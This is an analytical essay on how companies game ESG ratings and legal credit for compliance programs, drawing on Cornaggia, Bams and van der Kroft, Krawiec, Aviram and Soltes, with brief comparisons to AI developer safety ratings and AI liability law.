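Another possibility is that Sustainalytics changed how it measured a criterion at the same time as it changed the criterion's weight. Raw scores did become more volatile in those months, as this explanation predicts. Cornaggia and Cornaggia reply that a new measurement method should lower scores as often as it raises them, whereas the scores mainly rose. Their reply doesn't fully rule this out, because analysts might have reassessed a criterion when it became more important for an industry and found improvements that companies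 had made over several years. The fixed effects would control for a reassessment of every company, but not for one limited to the industries where the weight had risen.

Sustainalytics also does not appear to have chosen criteria to flatter the companies it rated, which would have meant dropping criteria on which they did badly. The average score on a criterion in its last month of use was 61.5, compared with 47.6 for new criteria in their first month, and scores had not been falling before Sustainalytics dropped a criterion.

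Cornaggia and Cornaggia favour a fourth explanation, which they call ratings management, in which companies used the feedback stage to claim good news on the criteria whose weight had just increased. They sorted the 163 criteria into preparedness (such as having a human rights policy), disclosure (such as reporting on supply chains) and performance (such as staff turnover). The effect was largest for preparedness, where a company can often satisfy the rater by drafting a short policy.

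The effect also tended to be larger for companies with more ESG funds among their shareholders and more sales in Europe, where customers and investors care more about such ratings. Cornaggia and Cornaggia concede that the shareholder pattern is "not stark" and that European regulation could explain the sales pattern. Their sales data are also weak because they applied figures from December 2022 to the whole period.

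Cornaggia and Cornaggia did not see the drafts, the companies' replies or the new policies. They infer deliberate gaming from when scores moved and which ones moved most. Some ratings improve without any action by the company. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation of 155 MSCI upgrades, which found that up to half of the companies were upgraded because MSCI changed its method. Investors who treated those upgrades as progress were mistaken, but the companies had not gamed the ratings.

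### Promises and results

A rating that gives credit for plans can reward a company before anyone knows whether it will carry them out. Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, checked whether the promised results followed. They took 169 measures from the rater Refinitiv's database, covering 7,232 companies from 2003 to 2020. They treated reporting, policies, activities and targets as promised performance, and controversies and measured results such as emissions as realised performance. They ranked every company against others in its industry on both kinds of performance for each year.

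Ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE mainly followed companies' promises, and often fell as actual performance improved. The companies did not keep those promises, even up to 15 years later. The result held when Bams and van der Kroft compared promises with outcomes within each of 14 topics, so it does not simply come from comparing, say, a climate target with a labour dispute.

Investors who trusted the ratings could end up with companies that did worse on the issues they cared about. A portfolio of the top-rated 10% of companies in each industry had 217% more controversies than the market as a whole, 77% worse labour conditions and 40% higher emissions. Investors who had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment, a public commitment to consider ESG issues, owned more of the highly rated companies. They bought shares when a company's promises improved, but sold when its actual performance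 improved.

Bams and van der Kroft tested whether higher ratings save companies money by studying an EU directive that required large companies to report more about their social and environmental conduct, but not to improve it. They compared companies in Germany and Austria, which had to comply, with similar ones in Switzerland, which did not. The directive raised ratings and cut the companies' cost of capital, meaning what they pay to raise money, by about 0.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that investors reward disclosure. It is weaker evidence of gaming, because the German and Austrian companies published more to obey the law.

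Two choices in the study probably affect the size of the gap. Bams and van der Kroft count activities such as safety training as promises, because companies report them in the same yes-or-no way as policies, even though training staff is something a company does. They also use controversies to measure conduct, and large companies may collect more of these for the same conduct because they get more press attention. Bams and van der Kroft adjusted for size in several ways but acknowledge that they could not fully remove this problem.

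*What you see is not what you get* (Kathan, Utz and colleagues, 2025), a more recent European study, reached a similar result using accusations of greenwashing (misleading environmental claims). It searched for cases among 848 large companies between 2015 and 2023 and kept 417. Of the cases it could match to ESG scores from LSEG (formerly Refinitiv), 246 involved companies in the highest-scoring quarter of the sample and 23 involved companies in the lowest. The highest-scoring companies were also often the largest, which campaigners have more reason to investigate.

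Kathan and colleagues then separated what companies claimed from what they did. Their measure of claims includes emission targets and policies on water and energy. Their measure of real performance includes greenhouse gas emissions relative to revenue and the number of reported environmental incidents. LSEG's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with claims and −0.26 with real performance. For Bloomberg's scores, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.18. Between 2015 and 2023, the average measure of claims rose by about 40%, while real performance stayed roughly flat.

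The two measures partly depend on the accusations they are supposed to explain. Kathan and colleagues weighted each item by how well it predicted the severity of greenwashing, and one of the items under real performance is a count of misleading communications. The negative correlation with performance is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Other researchers use a simpler method, subtracting a performance score from a disclosure score, but it did no better than chance at finding the cases. In one version of that method, the quarter of the sample with the widest gap contained 98 of the 391 cases, almost exactly a quarter.

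The study also found a smaller gap between claims and performance at companies that more financial analysts followed, especially those with high emissions. It found no clear effect among large companies. Closer scrutiny may discourage exaggeration, but analysts might also avoid companies whose claims they distrust.

Company size could help explain why ratings and conduct differ. Kleinman Center's *Mitigating Climate Change Through Green Investments* notes that larger companies get higher environmental scores from S&P Global even after researchers adjust for emissions. Larger companies may have better environmental programmes, or they may just have more people to write reports and answer questionnaires, which would make them better at gaming in Frankel and Kartik's sense. Neither the European nor the global study can show which companies wrote their reports to raise a score, so both give stronger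 evidence that ratings and conduct differed than that companies planned the difference.

### Would one standard score be easier to game?

ESG raters often disagree about the same company. Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* puts the average correlation between their ratings at 0.54 to 0.61, compared with at least 0.92 for credit ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six raters and attributed 56% of the divergence to raters measuring the same topic differently. For example, one rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. A further 38% came from differences in which topics they covered, and only 6% from how they weighted them.

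Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2025) warn in *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance* that a common standard could make gaming worse. They study how a company's board should reward its executives, and report that about three-quarters of the companies in the S&P 500 share index now link executive pay to ESG measures. In their model, executives can invest in real social performance or game the measure, and gaming does less damage when several independent measures are available. A board that wants more social investment than would maximise the share price should still use such measures, but tie less pay to them because of the gaming.

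A simplified example shows why. Suppose executives' pay depends on the average of several scores, and each extra point of gaming on a score takes more effort than the last. With one score, they inflate it by four points. With four scores that they must game separately, inflating one by a point raises the average by only a quarter of a point. They therefore stop at one point on each, and the average rises by one point instead of four. Real improvement would raise all four scores at once, so averaging doesn't reduce its effect on pay. For the same reason, Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher could encourage study by counting both the test and the homework.

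Using four ESG raters instead of one doesn't give investors more protection if a single published policy raises all four scores. Disagreement between raters doesn't prove that they are independent, since they may interpret the same sustainability report differently.

Disagreement among raters is also an argument for standards. Bams and van der Kroft think companies can keep making empty promises partly because investors struggle to compare ratings. A company with four different ratings can also advertise the best one. And if a real improvement raises one rating but not another, the company has less reason to make it. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found signs that companies rated by Sustainalytics managed their ratings, even though many other raters competed with it, so disagreement did not prevent gaming there.

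Some evidence favours combining ESG ratings over relying on one rater. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a study in which the consensus of several raters predicted later news about companies' conduct, while individual raters did not always do so. Standardising the underlying data has different effects from standardising the scores. If every company had to measure its emissions in the same way and have them audited, each rater could still interpret the figures in its own way, but companies would find it harder to choose a flattering definition.

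### The raters have interests too

A rating can become a less accurate measure of a company's conduct because of the rater's own incentives. MSCI's customers are mainly investors, who pay for its data and find it expensive to rearrange their portfolios whenever a rating changes. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes a working paper by Florian Berg, Jess Cornaggia and two colleagues on how MSCI deals with this. They reconstructed the scores that MSCI's published rules would have produced for around 16,000 companies a year between 2014 and 2022, and compared them with the ratings MSCI issued.

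MSCI sends some decisions to internal committees, for example when a rating would move by two or more grades or an analyst thinks the formula has misjudged a company. After these reviews, scores clustered just short of the point where a company's grade would have changed, a pattern absent from the original scores. Only 24.3% of the 129,702 cases reviewed ended in a new grade, and upgrades outnumbered downgrades by almost two to one.

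Berg's team interprets this as an attempt to keep ratings stable for investors. A company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after MSCI downgraded it. No such fall followed when a committee held back a downgrade, so investors may have kept paying too much for the shares. This distortion comes from the rater and can occur without any action by the rated companies. The same caution could even reduce gaming if the committee holds back an upgrade that a company earned with a new policy document.

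Commercial ties can also affect ratings. Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* summarises research on Moody's and S&P, two credit rating agencies that bought ESG raters. After the purchases, companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings got higher ESG ratings than companies that did not. According to Mirova's *ESG Ratings of ESG Index Providers*, raters that earn money by licensing share indexes seem to favour companies whose shares have done well, giving them higher ratings.

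The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005*, which has applied since 2 July 2026, is meant to address such conflicts. It puts ESG raters under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). According to A&O Shearman's *EU Regulation on environmental, social and governance rating activities published*, raters must separate their rating work from other business that could create a conflict of interest. An annex to the regulation, reproduced by the legal site Lexaris, also requires them to disclose how they charge clients, their main conflicts of interest and the limits of their data and methods.

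Medium and large raters already working in the EU had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* explains that those that gave notice of their plans may keep operating until ESMA decides, and that small raters get lighter rules for three years. Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026) reports that Britain will require authorisation from 29 June 2028, under rules its financial regulator published in November.

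Disclosure should help investors judge the rater, but it won't show whether a company has carried out its policies. The EU rules also don't end the exchange that Cornaggia and Cornaggia suspect takes place between raters and companies. ESMA's guidance covers an "obligation to consider issuer feedback", meaning feedback from the rated company. Such feedback can correct real mistakes, so banning it would also have drawbacks.

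### How far AI safety ratings resemble ESG ratings

FLI and SaferAI most resemble ESG raters in their evidence, since they also depend heavily on documents that companies write. A company can raise its FLI score for whistleblowing policies by publishing a policy, as Anthropic did, much as it could with one of Sustainalytics' preparedness criteria. But FLI sets no fixed weights within its domains, so a company cannot calculate how much a new policy would add to its grade, whereas it might have been able to with Sustainalytics.

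The ESG dispute over standards is also relevant to AI raters. FLI and SaferAI already rely on much of the same evidence, so a third rater that used the same documents would do little to discourage gaming. A rater that used other evidence, such as confidential interviews with staff, might do more.

The small sample is the biggest obstacle to repeating the ESG research on safety ratings. Cornaggia and Cornaggia had ten years of monthly scores for 300 companies. FLI's latest index has only 333 pairs of company and indicator, and its methods and reviewers change between editions. A researcher could hardly separate the effect of a new criterion from everything else that happened to nine companies in the same six months. Researchers will therefore have to rely more on close study of individual cases.

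ESG researchers could also compare the scores with crude measures of outcomes, including tonnes of greenhouse gas, pounds of toxic chemicals and thousands of news reports. But some of the harms that AI safety frameworks address are rare disasters, so a developer with poor safety practices might have a clean record for years.

AI safety raters are also funded differently from ESG raters. MSCI sells ratings to investors, and some ESG raters belong to groups that also sell services to the companies they rate. FLI and SaferAI are nonprofits, so they have less reason to please paying clients, though SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it rated. The EU rules would probably not cover their grades even if these counted as ESG ratings, because according to EU Monitor, the rules exempt ratings that nonprofits publish for non-commercial purposes. A nonprofit can lose the exemption if it charges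 companies to take part.

Far less money depends on AI safety grades than on ESG ratings. Funds holding more than a trillion euros had a reason to look at ESG ratings, and a downgrade by MSCI could lower a company's share price. There is no comparable evidence that investors buy or sell because of a grade from FLI. AI developers therefore have a weaker financial reason to game these grades than large companies had to game ESG ratings. That incentive would grow if funds or insurers began to use the grades.

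## What happened when the law rewarded compliance programs?

In American criminal law, a good compliance program can lower a company's fine or persuade prosecutors not to charge it, much as a good ESG rating can lower what a company pays to raise money. A compliance program is a company's internal rules, training, reporting channels and discipline meant to prevent lawbreaking. Federal sentencing rules have given credit for such programs since 1991, so researchers have had more than three decades to see how companies respond.

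### From defence scandals to sentencing discounts

In the mid-1980s a US defence department whistleblower exposed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks among military contractors. Fifty-five contractors then agreed to adopt ethics codes, train their staff, open hotlines and report their own violations. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec calls this a largely successful effort to fend off federal regulators.

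The US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, was deciding at the time how courts should punish organisations. One of its two competing proposals based fines on a company's culpability and ability to pay, and the other on the harm done and the likelihood of detection. At first, neither gave credit for compliance programs. The Commission dropped both after business groups lobbied for such credit and the defence contractors testified about their initiative. Lytton and Swenson recall the exchange as participants. Swenson chaired the Commission's task force, and Lytton was a lawyer at GE Aerospace, one of the companies it consulted.

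The resulting guidelines took effect in November 1991. Some people in the industry called them "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991".

Under the guidelines, a judge sets a base fine according to the seriousness of the offence, then applies a minimum and maximum multiplier that depend on the company's culpability score. A company starts with five points, which means a fine of one to two times the base, or $20–40 million if the base is $20 million. An effective compliance program takes off three points and cuts the range by 60%, to $8–16 million. Accepting responsibility for the crime takes off one more, and the range falls to $4–8 million. The lowest possible multiplier is one-twentieth, which is why people often say that the guidelines can cut fines by 95%. A company cannot get that reduction with a program alone, because it also needs credit for something else, such as cooperating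 with investigators.

Other authorities soon copied the idea. The Environmental Protection Agency and the health department offered lower civil penalties to companies with effective programs. In a 1999 memo, Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors to consider a company's program when deciding whether to charge it. In 2004, after the Enron scandal, the Commission tightened its criteria to require training for senior staff and an organisational culture that encourages ethical conduct.

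Yet judges have almost never granted the discount. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the Commission's history of the rules, reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021 got a lower score for an effective program, and that 89.6% had no program.

Grilli and colleagues suggest that not having a compliance program may contribute to prosecutions. That's possible, but 70.4% of the convicted organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often have no formal program whether or not they break the law. To judge the effect, we would need to know how many similar firms without convictions had programs.

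Krawiec explains the low number differently. Small companies often can't afford a program, and their senior managers have often taken part in the crime, which disqualifies the company from the credit. Large companies usually have programs and negotiate a settlement or plea before a judge calculates a score. If Krawiec is right, most of the reward comes from prosecutors and doesn't appear in the sentencing records.

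### Krawiec's argument

Krawiec argues that this system encourages cosmetic compliance, meaning programs that earn legal credit without reducing misconduct. The argument has four steps:

1. The law treats a company more leniently if its compliance program is effective.
2. Courts and regulators can't easily tell whether a program is effective, especially after a violation. They therefore give credit for what they can see, such as a code, a training course or a hotline.
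3. A company can copy these visible features without preventing misconduct, and some misconduct is profitable, either for the company or for the managers who run it.
4. Some companies will therefore set up the visible features, collect the leniency and carry on as before.

Employment law offers the best evidence for the second step. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. The defence applied if the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. Many lower courts then accepted a written policy and a complaints procedure as proof of reasonable care. In a 2002 case, a Tennessee state agency won by pointing to a policy, a two-hour training session and a procedure that the employee had not used. In another case, an employee had complained informally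 to three managers at the supermarket chain Publix. The court held that the company did not know about the harassment, because she had not used the official channel.

Companies differ at the third step. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent lawbreaking. But honest companies also have to buy the standard compliance features, because a judge may punish a company more harshly if it lacks them. The law can therefore lead even companies that don't game it to waste money. Lawyers and consultants add to the waste because they advise companies on what vague laws require and sell the training they recommend.

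Kleinberg and Raghavan's result supports the same conclusion. No rule based on codes and training records can induce a company to prevent misconduct if the company can produce the same records with less effort. A court that could also see how the company had handled past complaints might be harder to satisfy.

### Do compliance programs reduce misconduct?

When Krawiec reviewed the research in 2003, more than 90% of the 500 largest American companies said they had an ethics code. There was little evidence that the codes changed what employees did. Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. They could not name a specific time the code had changed their behaviour, and some had never looked at it. Schwartz concluded that codes influence behaviour only "on very rare occasions". People may not notice how a rule affects them, though, and they are unlikely to remember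 what it stopped them from doing.

Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of program the sentencing guidelines recommend. None found that it deterred lawbreaking. In one, M. Cash Mathews compared the codes of 485 corporations with actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the corporation's reputation had more violations than others. Mathews suggested that executives of law-abiding companies may feel less need to convince people that their companies are reputable.

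The most relevant of the three is a 2002 study by McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers. It covered nearly every element of the recommended program and followed companies' violations of workplace safety law over time. The programs had no effect on violations overall. Companies with more of the recommended elements had more "willful" and repeat violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and her co-authors speculated that some companies use programs to hide managers' involvement or to reduce the company's liability for deliberate lawbreaking.

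That would be a clear case of gaming, but a correlation can't establish it. A company may build up its program because it already has a bad record. A program may also create evidence of what managers knew. If an internal audit finds a dangerous machine and nobody repairs it, inspectors can more easily show that the violation was willful.

Research on diversity training shows how a program can look effective when its evaluation measures the wrong thing. Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn reviewed twenty studies and found that training often made participants more aware of diversity issues, but there was little evidence that it changed their attitudes or behaviour. A company that surveyed its staff's awareness after a course could therefore honestly report a success even if they behaved as before.

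Krawiec sometimes claims more than this research supports. Many of the studies that found no effect relied on questionnaires, just like the studies she criticises for finding an effect. Together, the studies show that legislators and judges trusted compliance programs without good evidence, but they don't show that the programs do nothing.

Later legal scholars have mostly shared these doubts. Arlen (2012), who in the 1990s had defended giving companies credit for compliance programs, concluded that the guidelines do not achieve their objective. *Drifting Down the Dnieper with Prince Potemkin* finds little evidence that programs prevent crime or affect prosecutors' decisions to bring charges. If programs don't affect those decisions, companies have less to gain from a cosmetic program than Krawiec assumes, although they may still buy one because their lawyers tell them it helps.

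### Aviram's reply, and the case for strict liability

Krawiec, in *Organizational Misconduct*, proposes that the law stop giving companies credit for having compliance programs. Under strict liability, a company would face the same punishment for an employee's crime whether or not it had a compliance program. It would still have a reason to run a program that worked, because fewer crimes would mean fewer fines.

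*In Defense of Imperfect Compliance Programs* (Aviram, 2005) accepts for the sake of argument that courts can't tell good programs from bad ones, but rejects the remedy. Aviram points out that companies also fear customers, employees and investors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost many of its clients over the Enron scandal well before any court punished it.

Aviram gives the example of Acme, a company that gains $5 from some misconduct. An effective program costs $3 and stops the misconduct, while a sham program costs $1 and does nothing. The fine is $10, or $5 with either program, because the court can't tell them apart. Boycotts cost Acme another $6 if it has no program and $3 if it has a sham, since some customers recognize the sham. Aviram calculates the result under the existing law with boycotts, and the table adds the other three combinations using the same figures.

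| | No program | Sham program | Effective program | Acme's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for programs, with boycotts | −$11 | −$4 | −$3 | Effective |
| Credit for programs, no boycotts | −$5 | −$1 | −$3 | Sham |
| Strict liability, with boycotts | −$11 | −$9 | −$3 | Effective |
| Strict liability, no boycotts | −$5 | −$6 | −$3 | Effective |

Aviram's own figures support Krawiec, because strict liability leads Acme to choose the effective program even without boycotts. Boycotts can make up for the court's ignorance, as Aviram says, but under the existing law Acme would switch to the sham if boycotts over it cost less than $2. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (2025) uses a more general model and similarly concludes that discounts for compliance programs, or for companies that report their own crimes, can increase social harm by making misconduct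 more profitable.

The example also assumes that the authorities catch Acme every time. Suppose they catch it only half the time and there are no boycotts. Under strict liability, Acme's expected fine is $5, which cancels its gain, so it loses nothing on average by having no program. The effective program still costs $3, so Acme won't buy it. The fine would have to be more than $16 to make the program worth buying.

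Aviram's best objection, which he takes from earlier work by Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, follows from the low rate of detection. If a company is punished in full for every crime that comes to light, it has a reason not to look for crimes it could hide. It might train its staff well but avoid audits and hotlines. To address this, Krawiec would reduce punishment for companies that cooperate with investigators and would keep some internal findings out of court. Aviram answers that neither change would protect a company from public anger when it reveals a crime. That's true, but giving credit for programs doesn't fully protect it either. Krawiec's amended version has the advantage that a court can tell whether a company reported a crime much more easily than whether a training course prevented one.

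Aviram also argues that a program can do some good even if it doesn't work. After a run of scandals, people may overestimate the risk of fraud and avoid sound investments. If the risk is 5% but investors believe it is 50%, a program that reassures them may bring their beliefs closer to the truth. He calls this a placebo effect. But reassurance can also make people underestimate a risk. If a reform cuts the risk of abuse from 10% to 9% but investors think it has fallen to 5%, they will take risks they would otherwise have refused. Aviram thinks this unlikely, because politicians and executives rarely bother to reassure people about risks they don't already overestimate.

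This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about boycotts, because the placebo works only if people believe in it, while public pressure makes companies adopt effective programs only if enough people recognise a sham. Aviram admits that a company can avoid public punishment more successfully by seeming to prevent misconduct than by preventing it.

### Lighter sentences are not evidence of prevention

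A 2026 study in *Regulation & Governance* uses Sentencing Commission data on organisations sentenced from 2011 to 2023 to examine whether companies with compliance programs get the leniency that the guidelines promise. Huang calls a program that a company uses to limit its liability "defensive compliance", by analogy with doctors who order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Organisations with compliance programs were convicted on fewer counts and received shorter probation. According to Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, they paid higher fines than other organisations under President Obama, about the same under President Trump and lower ones under President Biden. Simpson and van Rooij describe the evidence for defensive compliance as modest. Whether a company was publicly traded made little difference.

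The changes between presidents may reflect policy or which companies happened to be sentenced. If about a tenth of convicted organisations have a program, as in Grilli and colleagues' figures, there would be only around 500 with programs over thirty years, so a few very large cases could change the results for a single presidency. The formal discount can't explain much of the leniency, because judges granted it so rarely. Bargaining with prosecutors is a likelier explanation, though organisations with programs may also have better lawyers or have committed less serious crimes.

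The sentencing data also leave out companies that avoided conviction. *Compliance in Corporate Prosecution and Punishment*, a dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, finds that programs help large companies obtain agreements in which prosecutors postpone or drop charges. Sentencing data may therefore understate a program's benefit to them. The dissertation also finds that prosecutors and judges often defer to the symbols of a program without assessing its substance, which directly supports Krawiec's second step.

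None of this shows whether the programs prevented crime. Every organisation in Huang's data had been convicted, so every program in it had failed at least once. Companies whose programs kept them from ever breaking the law would not appear in the data. A shorter probation term shows how officials treated the company after the crime. To learn whether programs prevent crime, researchers would have to compare misconduct at similar companies with and without programs, and find a way to count unreported misconduct.

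### What prosecutors reward now

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first department-wide policy on corporate leniency. It covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, according to *Analysis of the First Unified U.S. Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Disclosure Policy* (2026). At best, the department declines to prosecute the company, and lesser outcomes include reduced penalties. To qualify, a company must report its own misconduct, cooperate fully and put things right promptly.

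According to Forensic Risk Alliance's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* (2026), the last condition requires the company to find the root cause of the misconduct, improve its compliance program, discipline those responsible and keep proper business records, including messages on apps that delete them. Prosecutors still use guidance from September 2024 to judge the program, including whether it works in practice.

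This policy partly answers Krawiec's criticism, because it ties leniency to things prosecutors can check, above all whether the company came forward. Companies can still game other conditions. A company can write a new policy as easily after a scandal as before one, and it can discipline a junior employee for something senior managers encouraged. Krawiec describes banks that tried to blame losses on "rogue" traders in this way, sometimes without success.

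Forensic Risk Alliance, a compliance consultancy, also reports that enforcement has declined under the Trump administration. It concludes that companies should keep spending on their programs, though it has an interest in giving that advice. When prosecutors bring fewer cases, companies have less reason to have a compliance program, whether cosmetic or effective.

### Could AI law repeat the problem?

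An AI developer convicted of a federal crime in the United States can ask for the same credit for its compliance program as any other company. Laws written for AI developers mostly don't offer such credit. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, but publishing one doesn't earn a developer a lighter penalty if its model causes harm. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to rewarding compliance programs, since a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act.

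A 2025 California bill, SB 813 by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have gone further by letting private organisations certify AI models and giving developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year.

Krawiec's second step applies fairly strongly to such a scheme. A court can at least look up how often a factory has broken safety rules, but a careless AI developer may have a clean record. Safety documents also cost less than months of testing, and a developer that skips the testing can release its model sooner.

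A certifier could do better than a court by testing the model and questioning staff before anything went wrong, since Krawiec thinks a compliance program's effectiveness is hardest to judge after a violation. This would help less if developers could choose and pay their own certifiers, because the certifiers would then have a reason to be lenient, much as some ESG raters seem to favour companies that already buy other services from the raters' owners.

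Strict liability also has a weakness here that rarely matters for the corporate crimes Krawiec discusses. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over little more than one that would bankrupt it once. That is a reason to check developers' safety practices in advance, but lawmakers don't have to give developers legal protection in return. A law could require certification and leave developers fully liable, so that a certificate obtained with good paperwork wouldn't reduce the damages they owe.

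## How can a compliance program be tested?

A compliance program succeeds by preventing misconduct, which makes its success hard to measure. If a company trains 10,000 employees and then uncovers five bribes, nobody can tell how many bribes there would have been without the training, or how many the company missed. Companies often know little more about this than a court does. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) cites a survey in which 70% of companies tried to measure the effect of their programs. Only half of those, or about a third of all companies surveyed, were reasonably confident that they were doing it properly.

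Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, doesn't try to estimate the missing number. He divides a program into parts and tests each part against its own aim:

- **Prevention**, through careful hiring, training and advice lines for staff who face a hard decision.
- **Detection**, through whistleblower hotlines and software that searches payments or emails for signs of misconduct.
- **Alignment with regulation**, through policies that fit the company's actual risks and clear responsibility for enforcing them.

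Under his proposal, prosecutors would give a company credit only if it had at least one measure for each aim and rigorous evidence that each measure worked. A company with a good hotline but no training would get no credit.

A simple test can sometimes show whether employees follow a rule, which a quiz about the rules cannot do. Two investment banks gave new analysts an exam, told them not to look up answers on the internet, and promised that nobody would lose their job for failing. More than twenty analysts looked up answers anyway, on company computers, and the banks dismissed them.

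A company could pass tests of every part of its compliance program without anyone knowing how much misconduct the program prevents overall.

### Figures that only look like evidence

Soltes describes five mistakes companies make when they measure their programs. He presents each as a plausible answer to a question the Justice Department asks about compliance.

| Mistake | What a company might report | What is missing |
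|---|---|---|
| Incomplete metric | It disciplined nine people last year | The number of violations. Nine would suggest strict enforcement; fifty, with penalties only for junior staff, would suggest the opposite |
| Invalid metric | 95% of employees completed the training | Whether they learned anything |
| Metric that only hindsight can check | Senior leaders gave many speeches about integrity | What they do when integrity is costly |
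| Legal metric used as a compliance metric | Every employee signed the policy | Whether they read it or follow it |
| Biased survey | Most respondents would report misconduct | The views of people who saw misconduct and ignored the survey |

In one survey, half of the companies used completion rates to judge their training. Soltes compares this to judging a teacher by how many students hand in their final exam. Signed policies make it easier to dismiss someone who breaks the rules, but that is a different purpose from changing behaviour.

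Soltes's example of the third mistake is Goldman Sachs, which had long told the public that it followed the letter and spirit of the law. After the bank paid a $550 million penalty in 2010, a shareholder sued it over those statements, and Goldman's lawyers replied that most of them were "puffery". Soltes takes this as an admission that the bank had never been committed to its principles. That goes too far, because lawyers can argue that investors shouldn't rely on a statement without conceding that executives didn't believe it. But the reply does show that a company may dismiss its own statements as nearly meaningless once someone relies on them.

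Soltes also rejects spending as a measure, because a larger budget may pay for more window dressing and a smaller one may mean that the company has become more efficient. Prosecutors put more weight on money. In October 2026, A. Tysen Duva, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said it was critically important for boards and executives to approve ample resources for compliance, according to Appel (2026) in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*. These positions are compatible, since a program can fail for lack of money even though a generous budget doesn't show that it works.

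Comparisons with other companies are hard to interpret too. In 2016 the median client of NAVEX, the largest hotline provider, received 1.4 reports for every 100 employees. A company with half that rate may have less misconduct, or its employees may not trust the hotline.

Adding more metrics doesn't help much. In January 2017 a roundtable held by the US health department's inspector general produced a list of 582 metrics. The organisers said that no company would need them all, but Soltes found it hopelessly unclear which ones a company should choose. A company that wants to look good could pick the metrics it already does well on.

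### What to measure instead

To evaluate training, Soltes would test employees before and after the course, drawing each test's questions at random from the same bank so that the easy ones didn't all end up in the second test. Another test weeks or months later would show what employees remembered. The company would then check whether trained employees committed fewer violations than untrained ones, after adjusting for differences such as position and past conduct.

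The last step is the hardest, because the company can count only the violations it detects. Suppose it trains staff in half its offices, and the training also encourages them to report problems. Staff in the trained offices commit eight violations, and the company detects six. Staff in the other offices commit ten, and it detects five. The training has cut violations by a fifth, but the trained offices look worse. Soltes acknowledges that the comparison is less informative when a company is bad at detecting misconduct, and suggests adjusting for the likelihood of detection.

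If managers train the riskiest offices first, the course may appear to cause violations. A randomised trial would avoid this by choosing the order by lot, whereas Soltes relies on statistical adjustment. Even with random assignment, a trial would need a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on employees reporting it.

He proposes similar comparisons for the other parts of a program:

- **Discipline.** The company would compare penalties for the same offence. If people who bring in a lot of revenue get off more lightly, it isn't enforcing its rules consistently.
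- **Hotlines.** The company would adjust the number of calls for things like the size of its workforce and how easy the hotline is to use, and attribute the remaining rise or fall to changes in alleged misconduct. This could mislead if, say, a scandal at another company made people more willing to call.
- **Detection software.** The company would count the misconduct that the software newly catches, but also any that goes unreported because employees assume the software will find it. It would also count the false alarms that waste investigators' time.

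Soltes believes prosecutors could publish these methods without making them easy to game. That seems optimistic when the company supplies the data, because a company that records only the violations it punishes will appear to punish every violation.

### Calling the hotline

Soltes then ran a test that needed no company's cooperation. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, examined the whistleblower hotlines of 250 companies, drawn at random from 685 large and medium-sized US companies on the stock market. He checked whether an employee could reach each hotline, then used web forms and email to send four invented concerns:

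- A city council member who influences zoning decisions has asked to use the company's parking lot for an event at their child's school.
- A supervisor has suggested delaying payment of some invoices to balance the quarter's budget.
- A photograph shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally, holding a sign with a swastika.
- A manager assigns clients to employees who will drink with them, but the writer doesn't drink for religious reasons.

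Each message ended with a request for advice, so that the staff of a working hotline would have something to answer. Experienced compliance officers commented on the drafts, and Soltes made the final versions more casual because the first ones were too precise to be realistic. He sent the messages in random order over two months. He dropped a plan to use the telephone too, because the people taking his calls wrote down very different versions of the same concern.

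About two weeks after each message, Soltes recorded the date and text of any reply, ignoring automatic acknowledgements. He coded an inquiry as closed if the company closed the case without answering or sent nothing within 14 days. Many companies asked for more details, but he never supplied them, so every company had to respond to the same information.

He was able to check access at 231 companies and found at least one obstacle at 49 of them, about a fifth. Of the 53 obstacles, 20 were links to a hotline provider's general website, and the provider's staff told callers to get the right address from their company. Another 13 were incomplete or non-functioning web forms. Dead phone lines and bounced emails accounted for only six. One supposedly anonymous email hotline accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said it was a wrong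 number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an anonymous report.

Companies that received the messages usually replied.

| Concern | Companies | Closed without a reply | Average days to first reply | Average length of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 | 116 words |
| Invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 175 words |
| Rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 | 135 words |
| Drinking with clients | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 | 145 words |

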